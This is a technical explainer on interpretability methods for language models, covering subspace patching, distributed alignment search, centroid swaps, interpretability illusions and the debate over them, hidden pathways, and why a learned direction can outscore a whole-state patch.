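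Later layers can also write a removed component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected its direction out at all 80 layers of a model. The behaviour it studied fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, while removing a random direction left it at 19. Removing a direction at every layer lowers the risk of missing a real role but raises the risk of general damage to the model, so the scores on judgement and unrelated text matter most in this case.

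### The closest test of what survives

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that removed a topic direction from a language model and then measured how well the model still answered questions about within-topic content. The closest match, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), studied grammar and meaning using about 2,000 short sentences and DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

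One study built a syntax centroid for each sentence by averaging the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and a meaning centroid by averaging those of its translations into six languages. It projected one of the two centroids out of the sentence's activation, then tried to identify the sentence's part-of-speech sequence, out of 96, and its paraphrase from the result. The paraphrase counted as found if it ranked among the three most similar candidates.

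| Centroid removed | Syntax accuracy | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax, from an unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Meaning, from an unrelated sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

If sentences with the same syntax count as a region, the centroid hypothesis predicts this pattern. Removing the region's centroid hides which region a sentence belongs to and leaves the content that varies within the region readable.

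However, each score comes from the best layer for that row, so an ablation could do a lot of harm in some layers without changing the scores in the table. A second measure, based on which sentences are each other's neighbours, gave less favourable results. Removing the syntax centroid clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers.

Acevedo and colleagues also projected out raw centroids. Removing an unrelated syntax centroid had a surprisingly strong effect on syntactic similarity in the middle layers. They don't explain this, but one possible reason is that every raw centroid contains the common component. They didn't change activations while the model generated text, so the results show what a probe can read after the ablation, not what the model uses.

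### When steering works but use is not shown

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested sufficiency and use separately, using only values that a feature takes on ordinary inputs. Its main example is whether a model declines to answer a question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" because it lacks the information. Earlier work had found two sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish names the model has information about from names it doesn't.

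Steering with the unknown-name feature raised the share of unanswered questions from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far outside its normal range. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself and was applied from the name to the end of the prompt. When Che and Li edited only the last token of the name, setting the feature to 15.5, a high but ordinary value, changed the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 117.8, when its highest normal value was 31.7, raised the share by 12 points.

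The known-name feature failed a similar test. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

For the main tests, they paired an input that tends to produce the behaviour (input 1) with an input that doesn't (input 0). Let $B_{ij}$ be the average behaviour on input $i$ when the feature has its value from input $j$. For example, $B_{01}$ is the behaviour on input 0 with the feature's value from input 1. Then

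$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{B_{11} - B_{00}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{B_{11} - B_{00}}$$

The denominator is the difference in behaviour between the two inputs without any intervention. Installation and removal are both swaps. Installation measures how far the feature's value is enough to produce the behaviour, and removal measures how far the behaviour depends on that value.

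A third test, downstream rescue, edits an earlier part of the model so that both the feature and the behaviour change. It then restores the feature's normal value at the later layer, with the earlier edit still in place. The score is the share of the behavioural change that this reverses.

| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
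| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| The same features, matched more exactly | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The scores for the two single features come from only 148 pairs, and none of the effects is clearly different from zero. The interval for installing the unknown-name feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the model might still use that feature to a moderate degree, but the steering result isn't evidence that it does.

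The verb agreement features provide an example of a clear positive result. These 147 features track whether a subject is singular or plural. Che and Li tested them on 232 pairs such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", with nouns not used to choose the features. Replacing the features' contributions with the opposite group's averages, which is close to a centroid swap limited to these features, worked as well as using paired values. Installation scored 0.957 and removal 0.965. Random sets of 147 features moved the difference between the two verbs' logits by at most 0.65, compared with a natural difference of 7.32.

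The last row of the table uses the same features but writes their values into the activation differently. The first method adds each feature's direction in proportion to the requested change. The method in the last row searches for a change to the activation that makes the feature values the autoencoder computes almost exactly equal to the requested ones. It matched the requested values far better, but installation and rescue both scored lower. Later layers receive the activation, not the autoencoder's feature values, so matching those values more closely needn't produce more natural behaviour.

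The two known–unknown directions are the most relevant to topics because each is a difference between two group means, like $\delta$ in the LEACE formula. Llama declined 120 of 400 questions about known names and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Installing the unknown value on the known-name questions raised the number declined from 120 to 280, but removing it on the unknown-name questions lowered the number only from 299 to 287. A researcher who ran only the installation test would have concluded that the model relies on this direction.

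The weak rescue counts against redundancy as an explanation for the weak removal. If the model needed only one of its two copies of the topic, restoring one copy should be enough for a strong rescue. But the earlier edit lowered the count from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised it only to 262. In Gemma the pattern was reversed, with removal much stronger than installation, which could mean that the direction is one of several components that the model needs together. Gemma's rescue score is too uncertain to add much, because it rests on 2 answers out of 22.

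## How can patching a subspace look causal when the model does not use it?

Che and Li found a direction in Llama that changed the model's answers when they installed it, but removing it had little effect. Subspaces found by training can be more misleading, because swapping one can change the answer even though it doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens and calls it an interpretability illusion.

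### Mixing a direction that varies with a direction that matters

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the later layers output the second one. The base activation is $b = (-1, 0)$ and the source activation is $s = (1, 0)$. The two activations differ only in the first coordinate, which the later layers ignore, so the output is 0 for both inputs.

A researcher now swaps the component along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

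$$b + \big(v \cdot (s - b)\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The output rises by 1, although replacing the entire activation doesn't change it. The inputs differ by 2 along the first coordinate, and the patch changes the second coordinate by half that amount, even though the second coordinate never changes on ordinary inputs.

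Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never changes the output. They call it dormant if swapping in values from ordinary inputs hardly changes the output, but some other value would change it. Here the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

As explained earlier, distributed alignment search (DAS) favours the direction halfway between the centroid difference and the direction the model reads. Here those are the disconnected and dormant directions, which are at right angles, so training for a large effect favours an equal mix of the two.

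For topics, one direction might have film texts at −1 and sport texts at 1, but be ignored by all later layers. A second, dormant direction might stay at 0 for both topics, but make the model answer "sport" if anything activated it. Swapping along the mixture of the two directions changes "film" to "sport", and leaves the verdict the same if the dormant direction affects only the topic answer. A swap between two film texts does nothing. The subspace would get perfect cause and isolation scores, and the researcher would report that it carries the topic.

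Patching the whole state reveals the problem in the two-coordinate example, but it doesn't always. Makelov and colleagues also describe a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is 0 without patching, so the output is $x$ and comes from the third unit. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching along this direction gives an IIA of 100%, the same as patching the third unit or the whole state.

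### Name positions in GPT-2

In a real model, the hidden layer of an MLP has many disconnected directions. An MLP expands the vector at a token into a longer hidden vector, then multiplies that by a matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, to get the update for the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the hidden vector has 3,072 coordinates and the update has 768, so the hidden vector can change within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the update.

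Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John described earlier, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model finds this name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

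Makelov and colleagues trained a one-dimensional DAS subspace in the hidden layer of that MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Base and source differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model predict the repeated name. They measured the fractional logit difference decrease:

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d}$$

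where $d$ is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. A patch with no effect scores 0%, and an average above 100% suggests that the patch makes the model prefer the repeated name more often than not.

To test for an illusion, they split each learned direction into the part that does not affect the next components and the part that does, called the row-space part. For the MLP, the next component is $W_{\text{out}}$. For the residual stream, every direction affects at least one later component, so they used the three main heads that copy the name.

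| Patch | FLDD | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

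The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, which can't affect anything by itself. Patching the whole hidden vector slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the row-space part keeps nearly all of the effect. (The learned direction there also beats the whole-state patch, which the next section discusses.)

The two parts of the MLP direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts. The ignored part also separates the two name orders much better than the row-space part.

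One dimension might be too few to capture how the MLP stores name order, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the test with 100. The MLP subspace then scored 62%, and patching it changed 13% of the answers. Next, they split each of the 100 basis vectors in the same way and patched the 200-dimensional space that the pieces span. In this larger space, a difference along an ignored piece could no longer produce a change along a piece that matters. The score fell to 17%, with 2% of answers changed. In the residual stream, the same treatment left the score at about 200%, with 86% of answers changed.

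Another of their experiments used an MLP with random weights. They scaled its outputs to the usual size, patched its hidden layer, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. Whether such a patch succeeds therefore depends more on the MLP's position in the model than on what it has learned. Its hidden layer receives whatever the residual stream contains, and $W_{\text{out}}$ can write in any direction that later heads read.

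Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. For topics, this would include MLPs in much of the network, because the words of a text add information about its topic to the residual stream from the start.

### Changing facts, and editing them

They found the same pattern, but stronger, in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts from 8 kinds of relation. For each pair, they trained one direction in an MLP's hidden layer so that patching along it from a source prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along the learned directions often changed the fact, but patching only their row-space parts, or the whole MLP, had almost no effect. In the conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report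 that the difference between the two prompts' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the ignored part of the direction and 0.4 with the row-space part.

These patches are closely related to rank-one fact editing, which changes a stored fact by adding a simple matrix to $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a c^\top$$

Let $u_b$ and $u_s$ be the base and source hidden vectors. Adding $a c^\top$ to $W_{\text{out}}$, where $a = \big(v \cdot (u_s - u_b)\big) W_{\text{out}} v$ and $c$ is any vector with $c \cdot u_b = 1$, gives the same MLP output on the base as the patch along $v$. In the two-coordinate example, adding (−1, 0) to the output weights (0, 1) changes them to (−1, 1), so the base (−1, 0) produces an output of 1, just as it did under the patch. Unlike the patch, this edit is permanent, so the source now gives −1.

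The converse also holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the editing method ROME has nearly the same effect as an intervention that removes a single direction. When Makelov and colleagues dropped the ignored part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all its effect.

This would explain why ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues reported. An edit that creates a new pathway is still a good edit, since the point of editing is to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

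### Why they trust the residual stream direction

Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream direction that DAS found is genuine, so they don't conclude that DAS is useless. Besides the effect of the patch, they have two other pieces of evidence. First, they calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads from one name to the other. The DAS direction has a cosine of 0.78 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Second, they checked which components write along the DAS direction. The only ones that wrote different amounts for the two name orders were the heads in layers 7 and 8 that earlier work had identified as writing the name order.

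They recommend running DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and tracing which components write and read a direction before claiming that the model uses it. They argue that everything earlier components contribute at a token has to pass through the residual stream there. Information can go around an MLP's hidden layer.

This rules out the kind of illusion they found in the MLP, but patching a direction in the residual stream could still mislead, because later layers may respond to values there that no ordinary input produces. The test is also harder, because no single matrix determines which directions are ignored. They used three heads identified in earlier work, and a researcher looking for topic information usually has no such list.

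### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them helped develop DAS, and one, Atticus Geiger, also co-authored the conference version of the paper they criticise.

Wu and colleagues first object that the row-space test rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit, with direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row-space part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this part keeps only 20% of the effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output would be 1.8 instead of 5.

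The 20% comes from using a vector that is too short. The patch formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. At length 1, it transfers the full effect and the output is 5. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

But the mixed direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ passes the corrected test too. This network has only one output, so its row space is a single line. The row-space parts of both directions lie on that line, so the test can't distinguish the direction that carries the input from the one that doesn't. The test is still useful evidence in GPT-2, where the row space has hundreds of dimensions, but it can't serve as a definition of an illusion.

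Their more general point also still holds. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these can include directions that the next layer ignores. A faithful direction may therefore have a large component that the next layer ignores. They accept that directions like those Makelov and colleagues found in MLPs will be common, but regard this as a fact about the geometry of activations.

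Wu and colleagues also think the experiments give only weak evidence of a problem in real models. Patching the MLP direction changed just 4.2% of the answers, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of the original sentences right. They interpret this as a null result. FLDD can make a tiny change look large. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, FLDD is about 50%.

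That example is far from the actual case. GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Lowering it by 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1, a large shift for one component at one token, especially since several heads normally supply the signal. But few researchers would claim to have located a variable based on an IIA of 4%, so the MLP result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it has misled researchers.

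The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction can succeed by carrying a general instruction to give the source's answer, or by fitting incidental features of the two activations. They partly concede this in the conference version, where they say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and places, and a new template.

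The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Both groups conclude that the name order is in the residual stream and that the MLP hardly matters, and both want directions tested on new inputs.

Wu and colleagues treat a causal model as a faithful explanation if it predicts what the network does under the interventions performed. By that standard, the mixed direction in the three-unit network is a legitimate finding, because swapping it always transfers the input. Makelov and colleagues instead ask whether the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

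Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an MLP might contain two subspaces that carry a variable and cancel each other out. In the two-coordinate example, patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives an output of 1 and patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives −1, so one could say that both directions carry the input and always cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible for real models, partly because the same patching effect appears with random weights and partly because the cancellation would have to recur in many MLPs.

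The hypothesis about centroids and offsets concerns how the model processes ordinary inputs, so it needs the stricter standard. It isn't enough that a swap can make the model answer "sport" if the model doesn't use the swapped subspace to determine the topic of ordinary inputs.

### When a patch leaves the normal distribution

A dormant direction is one way a patch can produce an activation unlike any the model normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, found such shifts with three common methods: adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the patched activations as a group were further from ordinary activations than ordinary activations are from each other.

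Such a shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to it. It may lie entirely in directions that don't affect them, or they may use only the sign of a coordinate and not its size. In the table of six invented points, the centroid swap moves text 2 from (2, 4) to (8, 4). No sport text has a second coordinate of 4, but the later layers use only whether that coordinate exceeds 2, so the verdict stays "good".

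Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being made. A shift that never reaches the output is harmless for a claim about the output, but it could still invalidate a claim about what happens in intermediate layers.

The harmful shifts open what they call hidden pathways, which are units or directions that stay inactive on ordinary inputs but become active and affect the output after an intervention. Their example adds the difference between two class means, so it is exactly a centroid swap. The network has four inputs and three hidden units:

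- unit 1: $\max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$
- unit 2: $\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$
- unit 3: $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$

The score is the sum of the three units. If we relabel the classes as topics, a positive score means "sport". The sport centroid is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the film centroid is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so swapping from film to sport adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Text | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
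|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sport B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Film A | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Film B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Film A, swapped | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Film B, swapped | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both swaps change the answer to "sport". For Film B, the change comes through unit 1, which also produces that answer for real sport texts. For Film A, it comes only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four real texts. After the swap, Film A's fourth coordinate is −0.5, lower than on any real text, which activates unit 3. An experimenter who checked only the answers would count both swaps as successes.

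Grant and colleagues suggest projecting swapped activations back onto the set of mixtures of real sport activations. If this removes the effect, as it does in this example, they take that as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the set. But the projection moves both swapped texts to the sport centroid, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network scores 0 and so does not classify as sport. The test fails here because the projection also cancels the swap of Film B, which worked through an ordinary unit.

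A hidden pathway can also go undetected until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer and an extra input from the context. With ordinary activations, the third answer wins only when this input exceeds 1.25. After the swap of Film A, the threshold drops to 0.75. An experiment that used only contexts with inputs below 0.75 would miss this change. For the same reason, a topic swap that gives the right answers after "Subject:" and "Verdict:" could still disrupt the model when the text continues differently.

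### Training patches to stay closer to normal

The remedy that Grant and colleagues tested adds a penalty to DAS, called the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch should produce a negative text about sport, the target $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average activation of real negative texts about sport. For a patched activation $\hat h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}$$

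which rewards a patched activation for being near the target and pointing the same way. Training minimises this, multiplied by an adjustable weight, together with the usual DAS loss. In the experiment with Alpaca described earlier, small weights brought the patched activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only inside the learned subspaces, in place of the DAS loss. On an artificial task with ten classes, this cut the distance between patched and ordinary activations from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept IIA above 99%. The subspaces it found also worked better on classes absent from training. These results are encouraging, but the task was simple and its features were known in advance. The penalty also reduces both harmless and harmful shifts, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids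 activating hidden pathways.

The penalty has another drawback for topics. Its target is an average, so it pushes every patched activation towards the typical negative sport text and away from the details in that activation's own offset. An experiment meant to show that offsets survive a swap shouldn't reward removing them. The experimenter can still use the target as a check, by comparing the swapped activation's distance from it with the distances of real negative sport texts.

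### Does distance from normal activations reveal the problem?

That check, like the comparisons of length and density suggested earlier, assumes that misleading patches lie unusually far from real activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests this assumption by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks are to choose between "is" and "are", and between "he" and "she". Each pathway is inactive on all the test prompts, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour on them. Switching the pathways off after a successful patch shows whether the patch depended on them.

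They then tested how well different measures could identify the successful patches that depended on a planted pathway. The score is the probability that such a patch ranks above an ordinary successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest real activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and at most 0.62 on either task. The misleading patches were often closer to real activations than the sound patches were. A distance that accounts for how much activations vary in each direction, as an MFA's density also does, scored from 0.32 on one Qwen test to 0.82 on one GPT-2 test.

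Part of this may come from the experiment's mixture of patches, which included differences of means at up to five times full strength. Those patches produce activations far from any real one even when they work through the normal route. Distance might be a better guide among centroid swaps at strength 1. But on this evidence, the fact that a swap produces an ordinary-looking activation is no reason to trust it.

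Liu and Chen get better results by checking later parts of the network. They rerun the patched model while holding each later MLP unit within the range it has on real inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the answer's margin disappears. In the example with six activations above, this would hold unit 3 at 0, so Film A's score would fall from 0.5 to 0 while Film B's would stay at 0.25. The check distinguishes the two swaps, which the projection could not do.

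This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. When every unit stayed within its normal range but their combination was abnormal, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most of those cases, but not reliably.

DAS training can produce patches that work mainly through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the kind visible in individual units, they supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. These patches were all in the residual stream, so patching at a bottleneck does not protect against hidden pathways later in the model. In GPT-2, a penalty that keeps later activity close to normal cut the share of such successes from nearly all to under 5%.

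Results from planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on abnormal activity when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions that normally carry the answer. This test was deliberately unfavourable. The true rates could be higher, because the method misses pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

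### Is a plain centroid swap exposed?

A centroid swap avoids the specific problem that Makelov and colleagues describe because it adds $\mu_j - \mu_i$, which isn't optimized to change the output. If activations are constant along a dormant direction across ordinary texts, both topics have the same average there, so the swap doesn't move the activation along it. If the two-coordinate example had a film centroid at (−1, 0) and a sport centroid at (1, 0), swapping film for sport would add (2, 0). The output would stay at 0, correctly showing that the later layers don't use the topic.

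Real centroids are estimates, so they can differ along a dormant direction by chance. If activations vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.1, two centroids based on 100 texts each will typically differ by about 0.014. With only two texts each, they will typically differ by about 0.1, as much as the standard deviation itself. This is another reason to distrust regions that contain only a few activations.

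Choosing the best of many layers, tokens and numbers of regions also reintroduces some search, though far less than training a direction does. The test on new pairs of topics suggested earlier largely addresses this. Training a mask to choose which centroids and coordinates to swap, as Shafran and colleagues did, involves more search than choosing among these settings but less than training a direction.

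The centroid swap has no such protection against hidden pathways. The swap of Film A used only class means, yet it reached "sport" through a unit that real sport texts never activate. The risk is lower when the two topics' activations occupy similarly shaped regions around their centroids. A swap keeps the offset's length and direction, so if film and sport filled balls of the same size, every swapped activation would land inside the other topic's ball. In the example, the fourth coordinate varies among film texts but is constant among sport texts, so the swap pushed Film A out of the sport range. Holding later units within their normal ranges is therefore worth doing for centroid swaps too, even though they involve no training.

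Averaging also doesn't separate topic from features that correlate with it, as with the mostly positive film reviews earlier. Suppose sport texts usually contain numbers, because they report scores, and later layers use the presence of numbers to predict the answer to "Subject:". A centroid swap may then change the answer to "sport" mainly by changing the information about numbers.

The model uses the direction on ordinary texts, so this isn't an illusion in the sense of Makelov and colleagues. But the experimenter would still be wrong to say that the centroid carries a general representation of topic. Checking the later units wouldn't reveal this mistake, since they would all behave normally. Matching the two sets of texts for such correlates would help, but the experimenter has to think of them first.

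## Why can part of an activation move the output more than the whole?

In the experiment on names, patching one learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place, even though the whole-state patch also replaces the component along that direction.

Such results are common. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks that scores a patch by how far it shifts the log odds towards the source's next word. For each of the nine model sizes, the median ratio of DAS's score to the whole-state patch's score is between 2.1 and 3.1. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2024) reports a single sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole-state patch scores 100%.

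Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that most of the extra effect comes from the training objective, rather than from DAS isolating the variable and leaving out whatever interferes with it. They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds the effect of the whole-state patch at the same place.

### The effects of the parts add up

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and measure the output by the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. A small change $v$ to the activation changes this output by about $w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the gradient. Swapping a subspace $P$ adds $PP^\top\Delta$ to the base activation, and swapping everything else adds $(I - PP^\top)\Delta$. The two effects are

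$$w \cdot PP^\top\Delta + w \cdot (I - PP^\top)\Delta = w \cdot \Delta$$

and the right-hand side is the effect of the whole-state patch. To first order, then, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when swapping the rest would move the output the other way.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$.

| Direction swapped | Change to the activation | Effect |
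|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.92, 0.38), halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| (−0.38, 0.92), perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

Base and source have the same second coordinate, but swapping along the halfway direction raises it by 0.35, and swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers it by the same amount. The perpendicular part has a negative effect here only because the experimenter split the change along directions at an angle to the coordinate axes, not because anything in the model counteracts the variable.

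The section on DAS showed that the halfway direction has the largest effect when $w$ and the average difference $\delta$ are an angle $\varphi$ apart. Dividing that effect by the whole-state effect gives

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\varphi}\right)$$

The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees the whole-state patch has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has one, as in the dormant-direction example. The small tilt in the DAS section also inflated the effect. Swapping along $\delta$ alone, or along $w$ alone, gives exactly the whole-state effect, so a direction must combine $\delta$ and $w$ to exceed that effect.

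The formula assumes that all pairs share one $w$ or one direction of change. More generally, the average effect of swapping along a unit vector $d$ is $d^\top M d$, where

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big]$$

The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is the largest average effect that any single direction can have, and the sum of all the eigenvalues is the whole-state effect. A single direction can therefore have a larger average effect than the whole state only if the other eigenvalues have a negative sum.

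### What the training objective rewards

The model and the texts determine the largest effect a direction could have. A method's training objective affects how close it gets to that maximum, and Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish three kinds of objective.

Effect-seeking objectives keep rewarding larger effects. The usual DAS loss, which *MIB* also uses, is cross-entropy on the expected answer. Suppose a model gives "sport" a probability of 0.8 on an ordinary sport text. A patch that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.22, while a patch that raises it to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favors the second patch, even though the model's probability on the ordinary text is only 0.8.

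An objective that aims for a target effect penalises effects that are too large as well as effects that are too small. One example is the squared difference between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the whole input.

Representation-only objectives do not include the patch's effect on the output. This group contains difference of means, k-means, PCA and the centroid swap. A linear probe also belongs to it, even though, like DAS, it learns from labels.

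Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed CDAS, a variant of DAS, because they think maximising the probability of an answer makes steering prone to overfitting. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS performs the same swap as DAS but trains it to match the source run's whole next-token distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a probability of 0.99 in the example above would count as an error.

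To use CDAS for topics, a researcher should take the target distribution from the source text after "Subject:" and from the base text after "Verdict:". If the texts continued without these labels, the source's next-token distribution would reflect both its topic and its judgement, and matching it would reward a patch for copying both.

### Fourteen models at the last activation

The cleanest test is at the last layer's output at the last token, where only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits remain. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. We call this total effect $T$.

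Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS at this point in fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks about grammar, sentiment, facts and names. They started from the same initial directions each time and changed only the loss. With cross-entropy, the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models. With CDAS, it ranged from 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$, though single cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times $T$. With the squared-error loss, which used $T$ as its target, the median distance from $T$ was 3%.

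Training with cross-entropy gave an effect significantly above $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction could exceed it. Nearly all the exceptions involved sentences in which the base's answer, "ever", already had a probability well under 1%. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong answer's logit equals that answer's probability, so making "ever" even less likely barely reduced the loss.

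The median angle $\varphi$ was large, at 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the formula allows an effect 3.3 times that of the whole activation. In thirteen of the fourteen models, the angle measured on the training pairs predicted the largest achievable effect on test pairs with a median error of 2% to 6%. (The exception, Gemma-2-9B, limits the size of its logits, which makes the first-order approximation worse.) This agreement is the best evidence for the theory, because the prediction doesn't require training any DAS direction.

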